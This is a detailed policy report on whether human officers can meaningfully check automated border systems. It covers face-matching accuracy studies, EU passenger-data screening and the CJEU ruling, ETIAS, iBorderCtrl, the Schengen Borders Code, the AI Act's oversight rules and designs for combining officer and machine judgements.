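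A search lets officers check some risk flags that they couldn't check just by looking. The European Commission (2020), reviewing the EU's screening of air passengers, describes a traveller with no police record whose booking fitted a pattern taken from earlier drug smugglers. Officers arrested the traveller on arrival with 4 kg of heroin. A search can settle a suspicion of smuggling, but it won't show whether a visitor means to overstay.

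### Picking a face from a list

When software searches a watch-list or database for a face, it may return several candidates for an officer to compare by eye, which people do badly. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White and colleagues showed people a passport applicant's photograph above eight faces that an algorithm had picked from more than a million Australian passport photographs. Half of the lists included an earlier photograph of the applicant, which for adults was nearly ten years old on average. People had to find it or say that it wasn't there.

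In the first experiment, 36 students were right on 45.1% of the lists for adults and 39.0% of those for children. The second experiment included passport staff, gave everyone 18 seconds per list and mixed applicants of all ages.

| Group | Number of people | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
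| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Guessing at random among the nine possible answers would be right 11% of the time, so people did have some skill. But someone who always answered "not there" would have scored 50%, slightly more than the officers, without ever catching a fraud. The officers made about 60 of these checks a day, and those with more years in the job were no more accurate.

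The examiners wrongly answered "not there" about as often as everyone else. They did better because they chose the wrong face less often, so they found more of the right people and would have cast suspicion on fewer innocent ones. Only seven examiners took part, so their average is imprecise, but the gap between them and the officers is too large to be due to chance. White and colleagues couldn't tell whether the gap came from training, working alongside other specialists or natural ability.

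The search made the comparison hard because an algorithm that looks through a million faces will find strangers who closely resemble the applicant. A larger database will contain even closer lookalikes. The study also used an older algorithm. A modern one should put the right face at the top of the list more often, and its scores may leave the officer with only one or two serious candidates. But the strangers it ranks highly are likely to closely resemble the applicant too.

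The results don't transfer directly to a border. The officers were checking passport applications on a screen, with no traveller to question or fingerprint. The right face was also in half of the lists, whereas travellers checked against a border watch-list are hardly ever on it. The low-prevalence effect suggests that officers would miss more of the true matches at a border.

### Passenger data and the people who review it

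Many watch-list hits come from names instead of faces. Airlines keep a passenger name record (PNR) for each booking, which includes details such as the itinerary, payment method and baggage. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send these records to a national office called a Passenger Information Unit before the flight. The unit's computers compare the records with police databases and preset risk criteria. The criteria might flag a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, or luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay. Staff must review each match before the unit passes it to the police or other authorities.

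The reviewer of a name match must first check whether the Maria Silva on the flight is the Maria Silva the police want, and usually she is not. *Passenger data at German police* (2021) reports that Germany's system produced 111,588 technical matches in 2019, of which 1,960, or about one in 57, remained after review. Similar spellings cause many of the wrong matches, and the booking often contains no date of birth. In a letter to the Commission, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2021) warned that reviewers may be unable to resolve a match without one. A border officer has an advantage because the traveller's passport gives the date of birth.

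The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on this screening in *Ligue des droits humains* (June 2022), upholding the directive but interpreting it strictly. The court noted that individual review in 2018 and 2019 had found the automated match wrong for "at least five out of six" people. That figure comes from the Commission's review, whose percentages give the following numbers per 100,000 passengers.

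| Year | Flagged by the system | Passed on after review | Dropped at review | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 250 | 40 | 210 | 84% |
| 2019 | 590 | 110 | 480 | 81% |

Five out of six is 83%, which fits 2018 but is slightly too high for 2019. "About four in five" would fit both years.

The reviewers didn't approve all of the computer's flags. They also had more time than an officer at a booth, since the units receive the data 24 to 48 hours before departure. But the published percentages don't show whether the reviewers made the right decisions. Suppose that ten of the 590 people flagged in 2019 were involved in serious crime. The percentages would be the same whether the reviewers forwarded all ten along with 100 innocent people, or dropped all ten and forwarded 110 innocent people.

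The percentages also combine database matches with matches to risk criteria. A reviewer may drop a database match after establishing that the passenger is somebody else, or because they couldn't tell. Dropping a risk-criteria match means the reviewer decided that the booking wasn't suspicious enough. Without separate figures, nobody can tell whether reviewers reject the flags that are hardest to check as readily as the others.

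The flags were often wrong or impossible to confirm, and this affected many people. The EDPB applied the 2019 percentages to the EU's 2018 air traffic and estimated that about 5.5 million people were flagged in a year, of whom 4.4 million were dropped at review and a million were passed on. The estimate is rough because the traffic figures may include some flights whose data the units didn't collect.

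*Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues that five false matches in six should be ample evidence that the screening doesn't suit its purpose. The rate alone can't show that, because any search for something as rare as terrorism will produce mostly false alarms, and a flag that was right one time in six would be remarkably good. The stronger criticism is that a match that survives review may still be wrong, so the share of correct matches could be much lower than one in six.

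The CJEU accepted that false matches make the screening less suitable, but not that they make it unsuitable, since it had already identified some dangerous passengers. The judges added that its suitability "essentially depends" on the human review working properly. They had no measurement of how accurate the reviewers were, so they set conditions for the review instead:

- Each country must give reviewers clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a match deserves further examination and whether the screening is discriminating against anyone.
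- The unit must record its reviews, and may pass on a match only if there is reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime.
- The authorities may not take a decision that significantly affects a person on the automated result alone. Where appropriate, they must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the computer's.

The judges also ruled out self-learning software that changes the risk criteria or their weights without human intervention, partly because a reviewer might be unable to understand why it had flagged someone. EDRi's *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights* reports that the Advocate General, who advises the CJEU before it rules, had similarly thought human review could be effective only if people could understand the reason for the match.

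A reviewer can test a risk flag if he knows the reason for it. When told that the system flagged an expensive detour through a third country, for example, he can look for an innocent explanation, such as a stopover to see family. If he sees just a score of 82, he can only decide whether to believe it. He also needs the criterion's past results to know how much weight to give it, because the reason doesn't show how often people who take such a detour turn out to be criminals.

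### Travel authorisation before the journey

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will screen visitors who don't need a visa. According to Frontex's *ETIAS/EES*, people from 59 countries will need an authorisation before a short stay, and the system will check applicants for security, illegal immigration and public health risks.

Under the 2018 regulation that created ETIAS, the system issues the authorisation if its automated search finds nothing. If the search produces a hit, staff in a central unit at Frontex check whether the data are about the applicant. If they are, or if the staff can't be sure, the case goes to a national unit in one of the 30 participating countries, where an official assesses the risk and decides. The official must not refuse anyone automatically because of a hit on a risk indicator.

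This order is sensible because the central unit settles the applicant's identity, which records can often establish, before anyone has to judge the risk. The national official can also ask the applicant for more documents or an interview, which takes time that an officer with a queue doesn't have.

An official who has doubts but lacks grounds for refusal can issue the authorisation with a flag recommending a second-line check. The border officer then has to follow up a doubt that a colleague with more information couldn't resolve. If the flag comes with a reason, such as doubts about where the traveller will stay, the officer can ask about it. Otherwise he may ask only routine questions and learn nothing relevant. When an authorisation has no flag, an officer may wrongly assume that someone has investigated the traveller, though in most cases a computer will only have found no match.

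Nobody can yet observe how the reviewers behave, because ETIAS isn't running. The EU had planned to start it in the last quarter of 2026, but Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August that it had been delayed indefinitely. Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, considers a launch before 2027 unlikely, because the EU wants the Entry/Exit System to be completely stable first.

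The role of AI in ETIAS is also unsettled. Statewatch's *Europe's uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* reports that eu-LISA, the agency that maintains the EU's border databases, has said the system may use AI. Statewatch expects this to conflict with the passenger data judgment. The argument for a conflict would be strong if the software rewrote its own risk criteria, but the judges were interpreting the PNR directive and did not prohibit every use of AI. The EU's AI Act may not help for some years because, according to Statewatch, it gives EU databases already running by August 2027 until at least the end of 2030 to comply.

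### Kiosks that refer travellers

At Canada's larger airports, arriving travellers scan their passports at a kiosk, which photographs them and asks customs and immigration questions. They take the printed receipt to an officer, who lets them go on or sends them to secondary inspection, the Canadian equivalent of the second line.

A kiosk like this can refer travellers for very different reasons. If it couldn't match the traveller's face to the passport, the officer can compare them himself. If the traveller declared more alcohol than the allowance, the officer can ask to see the bottles. If a risk rule selected the traveller, the officer can't check the reason by looking. An officer who sees only "refer" can't tell which reason applies, and the easiest response is to send the traveller to secondary inspection.

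No figures appear to have been published on how often officers overrule a kiosk's referral, or how often they are right when they do. Judging the kiosk would require knowing how many referred travellers turn out to have broken a rule, and how many travellers chosen at random have done so. Suppose inspectors find violations in 5% of referred travellers. If they also find violations in 5% of the random group, the referrals are worthless. If they find violations in only 0.1% of the random group, referred travellers are 50 times as likely to have broken a rule, and an officer who regularly waves them through is making a serious mistake.

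### iBorderCtrl

iBorderCtrl was a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 with about €4.5 million from the EU. Its best-known part was an automated lie detector. Before the journey, a traveller would sit in front of a webcam and answer questions from an animated border guard, such as what was in the suitcase. Neural networks tracked small movements of the face and head, which the developers called micro-gestures, and converted them into a deception score. At the crossing, an officer would see a risk assessment that drew on this score as well as on checks of the traveller's documents and identity.

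O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent deception detection through machine based interviewing*, tested the lie detector on about 30 people. The participants acted out a scene about packing a suitcase and answered the animated guard either truthfully or deceptively. The software was right roughly three-quarters of the time, but with so few people, chance could move that figure by about 15 percentage points in either direction. The liars were also playing an assigned part and had far less to lose than a real smuggler.

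Even if the software kept that accuracy at a border, it would flag mostly honest people. Suppose it correctly classifies 75% of liars and 75% of honest travellers, and that 20 of 10,000 travellers are hiding something serious. It would flag 15 of the 20, along with 2,495 of the 9,980 honest travellers. A flagged traveller would be about three times as likely as the average traveller to be hiding something, but more than 99% of those flagged would be honest. Spending five minutes on each of the 2,510 flagged travellers would take officers about 209 hours.

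A more basic objection is that psychologists know of no facial movement that reliably indicates a lie. A traveller may look tense because she is afraid of flying, is struggling with a foreign language or has had trouble at borders before. If the software responds to tension, it will flag such people more often, and an average accuracy measured on 30 volunteers can't show that.

An officer cannot correct the score by watching the traveller's face either. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined many experiments and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. An officer who already knows the score may also read ordinary nervousness as a sign of guilt.

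Outsiders found it hard to examine the project's own assessments. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, asked the EU's research agency for documents, including those on ethics and results, and sued when it withheld many of them. In December 2021 the EU's General Court annulled part of the refusal but allowed the agency to keep other material secret to protect the commercial interests of the project's partners. Breyer appealed to the Court of Justice and lost in September 2023.

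The project's defenders replied that it was only research with volunteers, and that in any case a border guard would make the decisions. Having a guard decide protects travellers from automatic refusal, but it doesn't make the score more accurate. To correct a wrong score, the guard needs other evidence, such as a hotel booking or the contents of a suitcase, as well as enough time to look at it and the confidence to disregard the machine.

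Gallagher and Jona (2019) give one example of a guard doing so in an article for The Intercept, *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers*. Jona tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border and answered its 16 questions honestly, but it classified four of her answers as false. A Hungarian policeman told her that the result called for further checks, but nobody carried them out. He was right not to pursue them in her case, though he might have treated a liar the same way, and he knew he was taking part in a trial.

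No published study appears to have measured how often border officers follow a risk or deception flag, or how accurately they tell right flags from wrong ones. Researchers could at least measure how much a flag sways officers by showing them recordings of the same interviews, with a flag for half of the officers and none for the rest, much as Howard and colleagues did with verdicts on faces. If inspectors had searched the recorded travellers' luggage after the interviews, the researchers would also know which suspicions were right.

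## What the law requires of the human check

EU law puts a border guard in charge of automated checks, but is much less specific about what the guard has to look at, how carefully, and for how long. Defenders of iBorderCtrl pointed out that a guard would make the decisions, and a border authority can say the same about its e-gates.

Two EU laws matter most. The Schengen Borders Code sets out how countries check people at the external borders. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose and has detailed rules on human oversight, though these probably don't cover an ordinary e-gate.

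### What the Borders Code asks of a guard

Regulation 2017/2225 added the rules on gates and kiosks to the European Parliament and Council's *Schengen Borders Code* (2016) to prepare for the Entry/Exit System (EES). Countries can decide whether to use the machines, according to the regulation's preamble, which EU Monitor reproduces. If they do, a guard must supervise the machines and detect any "inappropriate, fraudulent or abnormal use".

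The strictest rules apply to visitors whom the EES registers. A guard receives the results of the machine's checks, monitors them, and either authorises the crossing or refers the visitor for further checks. The guard must refer a visitor if:

- the machine can't authenticate the chip or use its photograph, or the visitor has no EES record;
- the visitor fails one of the conditions for entry or exit;
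- the results cast doubt on the visitor's identity or point to a threat;
- there is any other doubt;
- no e-gate is available.

The supervising guard may also refer someone for other reasons.

Under Article 14 of the Schengen Borders Code, only an authority empowered by national law can refuse a traveller entry. It must give precise reasons on a standard form, and the traveller can appeal. The machine therefore has no power to refuse entry, and the law treats a gate that stays shut as a referral to an officer.

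Nobody has to give reasons for letting someone in, so the legal safeguards are strongest for wrong refusals, the error that officers already see.

It isn't clear how a guard "authorises" a crossing at an e-gate. Read literally, the code seems to require a guard to approve each visitor, as at the Moravita road crossing, but most e-gates open unless somebody intervenes. A border authority could argue that a guard who watches the results and lets the gate open has authorised the crossing. The code doesn't expressly require a separate action for each person, but it does require decisions to be taken individually.

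The literal reading would be hard to apply to a row of gates, where a guard has only two or three seconds per visitor, which is enough time to press a button but hardly enough to compare the faces.

The code is more specific about kiosks that collect a new visitor's data before the booth. The guard at the booth must verify that the visitor has the passport used at the kiosk and that their face matches the one the kiosk photographed. If the visitor doesn't need a visa, the guard must also verify their fingerprints. These checks prevent one person from using the kiosk and another from going to the booth. But the provision doesn't require the guard to repeat the machine's comparison with the passport photograph.

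The rules are looser for EU citizens. When the Finnish traveller from the earlier example lands in Lisbon, guards must still carry out border checks, but the rule about authorising each result doesn't apply to her. The code allows countries to let EU citizens use e-gates and doesn't prescribe how a guard must approve their crossings.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act also has an Article 14, which requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, an official EU page, explains that overseers must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person who oversees it must be able to:

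- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The law mentions automation bias, which is unusual in legislation, but it only requires the developer to enable the overseer to stay aware of the bias, not to show that the overseer can resist it. Awareness may not help much, since the Kent students who knew that some labels were wrong still missed about half of the mismatches labelled "same".

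The fifth paragraph of *Article 14* adds a stronger safeguard for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

If a camera in an arrivals corridor flags a man as a wanted murderer, this rule requires two officers to compare the pictures separately before anyone detains him because of the match. The word "separately" matters because Howard and colleagues found that another person's verdict sways people about as much as a computer's. The rule applies only when the search finds somebody, so if the camera misses the real murderer, the officers have no match to verify.

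The two-person rule also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exemption has to come from the law, so an airport manager can't waive the rule just because the queue is long.

### Whether the AI Act covers an e-gate

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which the act lists mainly in Annex III. Point 1(a) of the annex covers remote biometric identification, but not verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Point 7(d) covers systems that detect, recognise or identify people in border control, but not the verification of travel documents.

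The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply these exclusions to border machines.

| What the AI system does | Status in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport chip | Not high-risk |
| Checks the passport for forgery or a morphed photograph | Not high-risk under the border control rules |
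| Detects masks, solely to protect the one-to-one face check | Not high-risk on its own |
| Also searches for the traveller's face in a criminal database | High-risk, as remote identification |
| Compares live faces with templates in connected systems to identify people | High-risk |
| Gives a traveller a personal risk score | High-risk |
| Rates a traveller's credibility during an interview | High-risk |

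An ordinary e-gate that only compares a face with a passport is therefore outside Article 14. It should stay outside if it also looks up the passport number in a police database, because that search doesn't use the traveller's face. Adding a face search would bring it under Article 14, even if the developer put the search in a separate module, because the Commission assesses connected AI systems as a whole when their joint output influences a decision about someone.

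The example of the criminal database is hard to reconcile with other parts of the draft. The Commission says identification isn't remote when people consciously approach a sensor, as they do at a metro gate that recognises passengers. A traveller at an e-gate also consciously approaches the camera. The Commission may mean that she takes part in the passport check but not in the search of the criminal database.

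Two officers must verify a match if the search is remote identification, unless the law makes an exception. If the search falls only under the border control rules, one officer is enough, although the search is still high-risk.

EES kiosks may also be high-risk under the AI Act, because the Borders Code requires them to search the EES for visitors who use them to register. The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives a similar example, classifying live facial recognition as high-risk if it compares faces with templates in connected systems and reports identity matches to an operator. Article 14 could therefore apply to the machine a first-time visitor uses but not to a similar one used by an EU citizen in the same hall.

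The check on a returning visitor is harder to classify. The machine may compare her face with the photograph in her own EES record, which is a one-to-one check. The Commission's description of verification covers photographs on a passport or phone, or in a database that only the traveller can unlock, and the EES record is none of these. But the exclusion in Annex III depends on the purpose of the check and doesn't mention where the photograph is stored, so this is probably still verification.

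A high-risk system remains high-risk when an officer is added. The Commission explains that lie detectors are high-risk even when a human makes the final decision, because automation bias may lead that person to rely too much on the machine. The face-matching experiments suggest that the same could happen to an officer at an ordinary e-gate, but Article 14 doesn't apply there.

These guidelines are a draft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that even the final version won't be binding, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

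### When the rules begin to apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply to border systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The law that postponed the rules, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

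Some systems have more time to comply. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. AI components of the EU's own large databases have a separate transition period.

The omnibus also weakened a training requirement that applies to ordinary e-gates as well as high-risk systems. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. A border authority could probably comply by offering a course, without testing whether officers know how often the gate makes mistakes.

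### Solely automated decisions and manual checks

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Legislation can authorise exceptions with suitable safeguards, and the conditions are tighter for biometric data.

Refusing someone entry has legal effects. Under the Borders Code, a person makes that decision, so formally it isn't solely automated. But EU data protection authorities have advised that the human involvement must be more than token, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. A guard who signed a refusal just because the gate had stayed shut wouldn't meet that standard. The Court of Justice similarly made human review a condition of the screening in its judgment on passenger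 data.

An e-gate that opens by itself comes closer to making a solely automated decision. But the traveller it lets through has no reason to complain, so Article 22 gives little protection against false matches.

British gates come under UK law. Under the Home Office's procedures, the monitoring officer is to overrule the system when necessary, but a visitor from the United States or Australia can enter through a gate and stay for up to six months without speaking to an officer. Eligible travellers can choose a staffed desk instead.

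In the United States, the law requires an immigration officer to inspect arriving travellers, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) describes face comparison as a tool for that officer. If the comparison fails, the officer examines the documents by hand. US citizens can decline to be photographed and ask for a manual check, but foreign travellers generally can't, under a rule in force since December 2025 that lets CBP photograph them on arrival and departure.

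Visitors to the Schengen area can't avoid biometrics by choosing a staffed booth, because providing them is a condition of entry where the EES requires it. If a visitor isn't yet in the system and their passport chip contains a readable photograph, the Schengen Borders Code requires an electronic face comparison even at the booth. An officer doing a "manual" check may therefore still see the result of an automated comparison.

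### Five premises behind "a person is in the loop"

Officials often reassure people that a person is in the loop, so the decision is safeguarded. For an officer to correct a machine's error, five things must be true:

1. The officer sees the case.
2. The officer judges it independently of the machine.
3. The officer is able to detect the error.
4. The officer has the time and authority to act.
5. The check leaves a record that others can examine.

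EU law only partly ensures that the officer sees the case. A guard must receive the results of a visitor's checks, but the rules on e-gates don't explicitly require him to see the two photographs, let alone compare them. A screen showing only a green light might satisfy the wording, although Frontex recommends showing the pictures too. After a referral, however, a guard must deal with the traveller.

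The law mostly assumes that the officer's check is independent of the machine's, rather than requiring it. Under the Borders Code, the guard must take the machine's results into account, and nothing requires him to compare the faces before he sees the machine's result. For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. The two-person rule goes further and requires two people to verify the match separately, but both can still see the machine's result before they begin.

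The law also doesn't ensure officers can detect errors. The AI Act requires organisations to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence and training, and the Borders Code requires trained guards. Neither sets a minimum score on a face-matching test, even though the Sydney passport officers showed that experience and a short course don't guarantee accuracy.

Officers have clear authority to act, since a guard can refer a traveller even if the machine has found nothing wrong. The law is less clear about giving them enough time to check. The Borders Code imposes a general duty to deploy enough staff, but it doesn't limit the number of gates per guard or the length of a monitoring shift. Its rule on automated systems requires enough staff to help travellers use them, which is not the same as enough staff to check the matches.

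Refusals are better documented than admissions. A refusal comes with written reasons, and the EES stores both refusals and successful crossings by the visitors it covers. But an entry record doesn't show whether a guard looked at the faces. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and logs for remote identification must include who verified the result. At an ordinary e-gate, an inspector might be able to find out who was on duty but not whether that person examined a particular match.

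### The case for light supervision

A defender of light supervision would reply that these premises set an unfair standard. Officers at booths also compare faces under pressure, and the law has never required them to prove how accurate they are. A modern gate makes fewer errors than they do, and a guard who questioned every match would mostly delay honest travellers. On this view, the guard's job is to stop misuse, deal with exceptions and hear from the people the gate rejects, while the machine's threshold keeps false matches rare.

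The law gives this argument some support. The code expressly makes the guard responsible for detecting misuse, and it requires a person to deal with a traveller when the checks raise doubts. According to the AI Act's preamble, verification is exempt because it is likely to have only a minor impact on people's rights compared with remote identification. A false match usually does no direct harm to the person who walks through, although it may harm the passport's owner or the public.

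This is a good reason not to make an officer recheck every face. But if officers don't recheck every face, the border authority can't present them as a safeguard against false matches, and has to show that the machine is accurate enough without them. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to achieve appropriate accuracy and declare it to users. An ordinary e-gate is exempt from that requirement too, even though light supervision depends on the gate being accurate.

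## Ways to design the human check

A border authority can have officers compare the faces before they see the machine's verdict, though the law doesn't require it. The screen would show the live picture and the passport photograph, and the verdict would appear only after the officer answered "same" or "different". The verdict then couldn't influence the officer's first answer. Howard and colleagues found that seeing a verdict beforehand shifted people's answers by about one step on a seven-point scale.

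### Judging before or after the verdict

In an experiment published in February 2026, Kokje and colleagues compared showing people an algorithm's verdict before and after they answered. The researchers showed 86 people 120 pairs of faces and used an algorithm that was right 92.5% of the time. For a third of the pairs, the verdict appeared with the faces. For another third, people answered first, saw the verdict only if it contradicted them, and could then change their answer. They judged the rest without advice.

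Accuracy was 93.2% when people answered first and about 92.3% when they saw the verdict straight away, a difference that could be due to chance. Both were better than no advice. The paper's breakdown gives these errors per 1,000 pairs:

| Error | Verdict shown with the faces | Person answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled a correct verdict | 56 | 40 |
| Agreed with a wrong verdict | 21 | 28 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

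When people answered before seeing the algorithm's decision, they made fewer errors in total but missed more of the algorithm's errors, which are the ones a border officer is there to catch. The algorithm was wrong on 75 pairs in every 1,000. On 19 of these, people had already made the same mistake, so the algorithm's answer gave them no reason to look again. They disagreed with the algorithm on the other 56, but changed to its answer on nine.

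Kokje and colleagues suggest that delayed advice may suit passport control because it makes people more sceptical. People did accept fewer of the wrong verdicts they saw, but that count excludes 19 cases in which they had already made the same error as the machine. The figures give more support to sending disagreements to a second officer instead of back to the first. This would have sent 56 of the machine's 75 errors for a further check, along with 98 pairs on which the machine was right.

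Letting people choose when to see the verdict made no overall difference either. In another of the experiments, 80 people could press a key to see it, and did so for 27% of the pairs. They tended to ask when they were unsure, and then followed the advice whether it was right or wrong.

Research on other tasks is more favourable to having people judge before they see the machine's advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. In the first experiment, with 150 participants, a supposed AI system gave sensible advice on two cases and then contradicted the evidence on the third. Across both experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy most when it came before people had given their own judgement. Agudo and colleagues also describe a food-choice experiment in which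 people who judged first followed wrong advice less often.

The main drawback of having officers compare faces before they see the gate's verdict is the time it takes. People usually need five or six seconds to compare two faces, so if ten gates together admitted 30 travellers a minute, the comparisons would take 150 to 180 seconds of work every minute, enough to occupy about three officers full-time. Judging first would take much less time if officers did it only for travellers who reach a desk, but they would normally know that the gate had refused anyone sent there. To keep the verdict hidden, the gates would also have to send some travellers they had accepted.

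Judging before seeing the machine's result may also make an officer stick to a wrong answer. In the time-pressure experiment by Hua and colleagues, all the volunteers answered first, and even with the machine's help they were still much less accurate than the machine.

### Combining independent judgements

An authority can also collect the officer's answer and the machine's score separately and combine them with a formula, which researchers call fusion. The officer rates how sure they are that the faces match, software converts the machine's score to the same scale, and the average of the two decides the result. The officer then doesn't have to work out how much to trust the machine.

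Interest in fusion, or combining human and machine ratings, grew after a 2018 study led by Jonathon Phillips of NIST. Facial examiners and algorithms rated the same pairs of faces. According to NIST, combining the ratings of one examiner and one top algorithm gave more accurate results than combining those of two examiners. The examiners were specialists, though, unlike most border officers.

Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, tested when combining a less skilled person's judgment with an algorithm's improves accuracy. They reused the answers of 73 people, including 27 facial examiners and 32 students, who had rated 84 pairs of faces with 30 seconds for each pair. They averaged each person's ratings with those of an algorithm and compared the result with whichever of the two had been more accurate alone.

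They measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random same-person pair gets a higher similarity rating than a random different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ratings give 1. The algorithm scored 0.947.

The closer a person's accuracy was to the algorithm's, the more the average of their judgments improved on the better of the two. Phillips and colleagues call this the proximal accuracy rule. A person's AUC could be up to 0.092 below the algorithm's and their judgments would still be worth including, so including someone with an AUC of 0.855 could improve on an algorithm with an AUC of 0.947. On a second test, with 184 people and a different algorithm, the limit was 0.188.

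Averaging everyone's answers with the machine's on the first test gave a mean AUC of 0.962, but about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the machine alone. Including only people within the limit, and otherwise using the machine's answer, raised the mean to 0.969. On the second test, including everyone gave 0.944, below the machine's 0.958, while applying the limit gave 0.975.

The gains from selection are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers set the limits using the same answers they used to measure the benefit. The first test also used an algorithm from 2015. A border authority would need to find the limit for its own algorithm and officers, then check it on new faces.

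### A worked example of fusion

An idealised example shows why a weaker partner can help or harm. Suppose a person has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.4, about the same as the Maryland volunteers working without a verdict, and a machine has a d′ of 4.0. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that each one's ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1.

Adding the ratings with equal weight adds the two sensitivities, but it also combines the random variation:

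d′ = (1.4 + 4.0) ÷ √2 ≈ 3.8

This is worse than the machine alone, because the person's rating adds more noise than information. The best weights are proportional to each partner's d′, so the machine's rating counts for about 74% and the person's for 26%:

d′ = √(1.4² + 4.0²) ≈ 4.2

With no bias towards "same" or "different", the error rates are:

| Who decides | d′ | Errors per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
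| Person alone | 1.4 | 242 |
| Machine alone | 4.0 | 23 |
| Both, equal weight | 3.8 | 28 |
| Both, best weights | 4.2 | 17 |

When the person's and the machine's judgments get equal weight, the person helps only if his d′ is more than 41% of the machine's, which here means above 1.66. The limits that Phillips and colleagues found convert to roughly 65% and 43% of the machine's d′. One likely reason the 65% limit is higher is that people and machines make some of the same errors.

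The best weights also help less when the person and the machine share errors. In this example, the person adds nothing once the correlation between his random errors and the machine's reaches 0.35.

Fusion can improve a modern algorithm even less. An FNMR of 1% at an FMR of one in a million corresponds to a d′ of about 7.1, if the scores are normally distributed. Adding the same person's ratings with equal weight would lower this to 6.0, and the best weights would raise it only to 7.2. Fusion therefore makes most sense for skilled officers and for pictures on which the machine does badly. It also takes the same five or six seconds per face, plus the time to enter a rating. Officers would still need the power to refer a traveller whatever the combined score, because EU law leaves that decision to them.

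### Dividing the work

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes a third way to use people, besides advice and fusion, in which the machine handles the clear cases and passes the ambiguous ones to a person. Online platforms often moderate content this way. At a border, the machine would decide cases with very high or very low similarity scores and send those near the threshold to an officer.

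In the earlier example of 20 scored faces, suppose an officer judges everyone who scores between 55 and 80. The machine decides the other 14 cases without an error, leaving the officer four honest travellers and two impostors. If he misjudges 20% of these six, he makes about one error, compared with three when the machine decides every case using the best single threshold. But faces near the threshold may also be hard for people. If the officer can only guess, he makes three errors on average, so his extra work doesn't reduce the total.

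An e-gate already sends refused travellers to an officer, so in practice this design means raising the threshold and treating narrow failures differently from clear ones. An officer might compare the faces and admit someone who scored just below the threshold, but ask for fingerprints after a very low score. If 2% of 1,800 travellers an hour fell near the threshold and each took 45 seconds, these checks would take 27 minutes of officer time per hour.

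This doesn't help with an impostor who scores well above the threshold, because the officer would never see him. A good morph or a close lookalike can score that high.

The authority could instead leave the face comparison to the machine and give officers the work it can't do. They would examine damaged passports, question travellers whose plans don't make sense, and look out for children and possible victims of trafficking. This uses officers' time well, because they would find problems that a face algorithm could never correct, such as forged or incomplete passports. But nobody would then check successful matches. The authority would have to limit false matches through the threshold and its own tests, and stop describing the officer as a safeguard against them.

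A framework that Howard and other colleagues published in 2023 helps to specify such a division. As Edakoth and colleagues explain, it gives separate levels of automation to five stages of a biometric check. Applied to an e-gate, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | Ordinary e-gate | With more human work |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing the face | The gate's camera takes the picture | An officer takes another at a desk |
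| Processing the picture | Software picks and crops the best frame | An officer rejects a poor one |
| Storing the reference | The passport chip holds the photograph | An official inspects it before issue |
| Comparing | The algorithm calculates a score | An officer also rates the likeness |
| Deciding | The barrier opens above the threshold | An officer approves the crossing |

An arrangement can be highly automated at one stage and manual at another. At Moravita, for example, a guard made the final decision but didn't have to compare the faces. A tender that requires only "human approval" could therefore lead to a system in which officers press a button without examining anything. The best level of automation for each stage depends on the border and the people working there, and the framework doesn't determine it.

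### Keeping officers attentive

Software already tests airport baggage screeners by adding a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. It records whether the screener notices, then reveals that it was a test. An e-gate could similarly show an officer photographs of two different people marked with a green "match" and record whether the officer objects.

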